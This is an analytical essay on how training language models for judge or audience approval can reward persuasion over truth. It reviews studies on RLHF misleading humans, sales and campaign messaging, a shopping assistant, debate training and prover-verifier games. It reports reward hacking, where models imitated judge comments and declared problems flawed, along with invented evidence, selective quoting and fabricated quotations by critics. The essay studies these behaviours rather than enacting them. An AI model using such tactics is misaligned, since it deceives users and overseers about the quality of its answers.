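Suppose the model can't answer a question. The judge approves "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time, and approves a persuasive wrong answer 70 per cent of the time if it doesn't check it. A check always exposes the error, and the judge then rejects the answer. If the judge checks a share c of answers, it approves the wrong answer with probability 0.7(1 − c), compared with 0.3 for "I don't know". Bluffing is therefore more likely to be approved as long as the judge checks less than about 57 per cent of answers.

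If the model's guesses are right one time in five, some of them pass a check, and the share of answers the judge must check to discourage guessing rises to 80 per cent. If they are right more than 30 per cent of the time, guessing earns more than admitting ignorance even when the judge checks every answer. A penalty works better than more checking. If each exposed error subtracts 1 from the model's reward and its guesses are always wrong, the share the judge must check falls from 57 per cent to 24.

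The judge needs to check far fewer answers when the model can find the correct one. Suppose the judge approves unchecked correct answers 70 per cent of the time and a more persuasive wrong answer 75 per cent of the time. If correct answers always pass a check and wrong ones always fail, correct answers are approved more often once the judge checks about 5 per cent of answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of how little checking may be needed. A model was rewarded when an evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about its solutions. After long training, it had learned to get a "Yes" for incorrect solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on only 1 per cent of prompts prevented the collapse. This fits the last calculation if the model's tricks were only slightly more convincing than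 correct solutions. At the approval rates assumed above, however, checking 1 per cent of prompts wouldn't make a model admit ignorance.

### Do human judges become easier to fool?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter language models. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different reward models, one based on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on votes for general chatbot answers. The other language model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

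People then judged answers the model gave before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They could read the story or run the program, didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues calculated how often people accepted wrong answers, using only the questions that both versions got wrong.

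| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, worse than tossing a coin between the two answers. The trained model invented evidence or quoted real evidence selectively. The programming model's code became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

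However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious faults in the training. The software cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough to answer about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't reward it for being right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reproduced the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

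Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models enough of the story, used the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. In a second run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the original decline.

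The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument. Their criticism substantially weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, because a sender that can't observe the state can improve only its persuasiveness. It doesn't explain the human results, because the people had the story in front of them and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model.

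### Training for sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) replaced the evaluator with an audience. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages about the same item, and the model then trained on the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't compare them with the product description, biography or article.

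The trained models won between 50.1 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged misleading content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after the second version of training.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
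| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

In one pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "silicone", a detail missing from the product description. In a post, a trained model changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. The models made these errors even though El and Zou had told them to remain truthful.

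El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make some of the changes look larger than they are. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, Llama's 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27, which could be chance. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with the 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. Its election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

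Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false, so training for approval doesn't always reduce honesty. El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive to people, but not that false claims were the reason. The measured rates of deception depend on GPT-4o's judgment, although El and Zou checked its accuracy against human evaluators.

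### A shopping assistant that says yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. An assistant answered shoppers' questions about a product feature, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The assistant's data showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

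| The assistant's data | Claimed before training | Claimed after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The data don't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across all claims, including "no" and "uncertain", the normalised mutual information between data and claim, the measure used in the first section, fell from 0.30 before training to 0.07 afterwards. The three cases were equally common, so a shopper who had not asked the assistant would have assumed a 33 per cent chance that its data confirmed the feature. Before training, hearing that the feature was present raised that chance to 73 per cent. After training it raised it only to 39 per cent, so a sophisticated shopper would have almost ignored the claim.

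Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They define a "Bullshit Index" as 1 minus the absolute correlation between those beliefs and the model's claims, so 1 means the two are uncorrelated. The index rose by 0.285, and they conclude that the model had become indifferent to the truth rather than confused about it. But strategic claims can also raise the index. The adviser on commission would call nearly every product good because she earned more by doing so, and her claims would barely correlate with her beliefs.

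A language model classified the assistant's claims, but the true product data were known, so those results are fairly easy to check. The study's counts of subtler behaviour depend more on a model's judgment. Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the rater and found large increases in empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. O3-mini agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the human raters often disagreed with one another, so the majority is an uncertain standard.

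Despite the name RLHF, the training used no human feedback. The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group. In that paper, Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations, so the results show what one simulated judge rewarded.

*RLHS* also tests a remedy in which the judge learns the outcome before rating the assistant. The simulated shopper decides whether to buy, finds out whether the product meets the stated requirement, and only then chooses between conversations. The assistant can still make a false promise, but raising the shopper's expectations is no longer enough to earn approval.

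Two hundred people then used assistants trained in one way or the other. Their benefit from a purchase was −1 if the product didn't meet their requirement and up to 1 if it did, depending on the price.

| | Rated immediately | Rated after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
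| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The columns show how the simulated shopper rated each assistant during training. At least in these ten shopping scenarios, the assistant trained on immediate ratings gained almost no extra approval from real people by misleading them. It was much worse for them, but its advantage in immediate satisfaction was only 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The assistant may have learned to exploit the simulated shopper more than it would have learned to exploit human ones.

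### A judge that never adapts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. It cast eight votes on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes that accepted the answer. The researchers used reference answers to measure accuracy but not to train the model, so their measure of error doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

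Accuracy at first rose with approval, peaking at 72.6 per cent, then fell while approval kept rising. The model was exploiting errors in its reward, which is called *reward hacking*. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that imitated the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

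The shorter assessments show that the arithmetic above is wrong to treat the checking rate as fixed. This judge's parameters never changed, so it must have checked less because of what the model wrote. A sender that can reduce checking gains more from a false answer than the formula implies.

Equilibrium theory describes this game only in part. The judge rejected some answers, whereas a literal receiver would accept them all. But it kept responding the same way to each kind of answer, while a sophisticated receiver would learn that the answers had become less reliable and approve fewer of them. The model could therefore keep improving its reply to a fixed receiver. It was in a similar position to the adviser whose clients were always one round behind, except that the judge did not adjust at all.

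This also explains why accuracy can rise before it falls. As long as correct answers are the easiest way to gain more approval, training makes the model more accurate. Once improving at mathematics becomes harder than finding the judge's blind spots, the same reward favours persuasion. Equilibrium analysis doesn't predict when this shift happens, and developers without reference answers can't easily detect it because approval rises throughout.

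Small changes to the judging didn't help. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, reward hacking set in faster. When they required numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then declined quickly.

### Training the judge as well

In a *prover-verifier game*, the judge learns too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They first rewarded a model, the prover, only for correct answers. The prover became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

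The researchers then alternated between training a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones and training the prover to play two roles, depending on its prompt. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. Each new verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including ones that had fooled previous verifiers.

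In the theoretical version, the verifier commits to a rule and the prover responds, whereas in Bayesian persuasion the sender commits. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a suitable equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover can always convince the verifier with a correct solution and no prover can convince it with an incorrect one. The proof allows provers to use any rule, so it doesn't guarantee that neural networks will reach such an equilibrium.

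In the experiment, later verifiers were harder to fool. People also checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and were correct more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for accuracy, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

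The verifier's size affected whether training made it more robust. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power improved over the rounds, although some attacks still worked until the fourth round. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either, perhaps because the prover could easily predict its mistakes.

Under one alternative reward, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. A judge can therefore classify its training examples correctly by using cues that won't help it against a new sender.

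*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two tasks. One model solves the problem and stays fixed, while a second learns to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check. In equilibrium, the translation is faithful and checkable. In the experiments, solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but legibility was judged qualitatively, and a study with human readers is still to come. The paper also suggests that the original tax may have arisen because the earlier prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

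Kirchner and colleagues used known correct answers to train both players. That makes their method hard to apply to questions whose answers nobody can verify, where developers most need it.

### Adding an opponent

Debate gives the judge a second sender, who has a reason to expose the first one's errors. In earlier models of competing advisers, opposed biases can help a receiver. But the debaters here have more extreme biases than those advisers, because one wants the answer approved and the other wants it rejected, whether or not it is true. If their arguments were cheap talk, they would play the same zero-sum game whether the answer was true or false, so a false answer would win approval as often as a true one. Debate can help only if true arguments are easier to support or false ones are easier to expose.

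*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) studied debaters who had information that their judges lacked. According to Kirchner and colleagues, the study found that optimising models for persuasiveness alone, without correct answers, helped both human and model judges. Kenton and colleagues report that results without such an information gap were more mixed, and another study found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4.

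Kenton and colleagues went further and trained the debaters. One model played both the solver and a critic. The solver again earned the share r of judge votes that accepted its answer, and the critic earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the solver alone and 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

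Slower learning may explain part of this stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But the solver and critic both seemed to stop improving after roughly 40 per cent of training, which suggests that debate didn't merely postpone the decline. They also didn't show clear signs of the cycling found in *The Algorithmic Advantage*.

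Training did not make the critic honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward always favoured rejection, and by late training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer without reasoning first and in fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, although the solver's reply relied on capital letters and accusations.

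When its objections had no length limit, the critic made them longer and longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless designers restrict it.

They also summarise other work from 2026 that is less favourable. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics and found that the solver became more accurate, while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues approximated training by selecting the best of several arguments, and found that criticism improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

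A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues separated knowing the truth from convincing the judge of it. They trained the critic on fixed solutions with the correct answers available. The critic learned to classify the solutions accurately when that was its task, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded only for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy. A better-informed sender, even one rewarded for the truth, is therefore of limited use to a judge that can't recognise a good argument.
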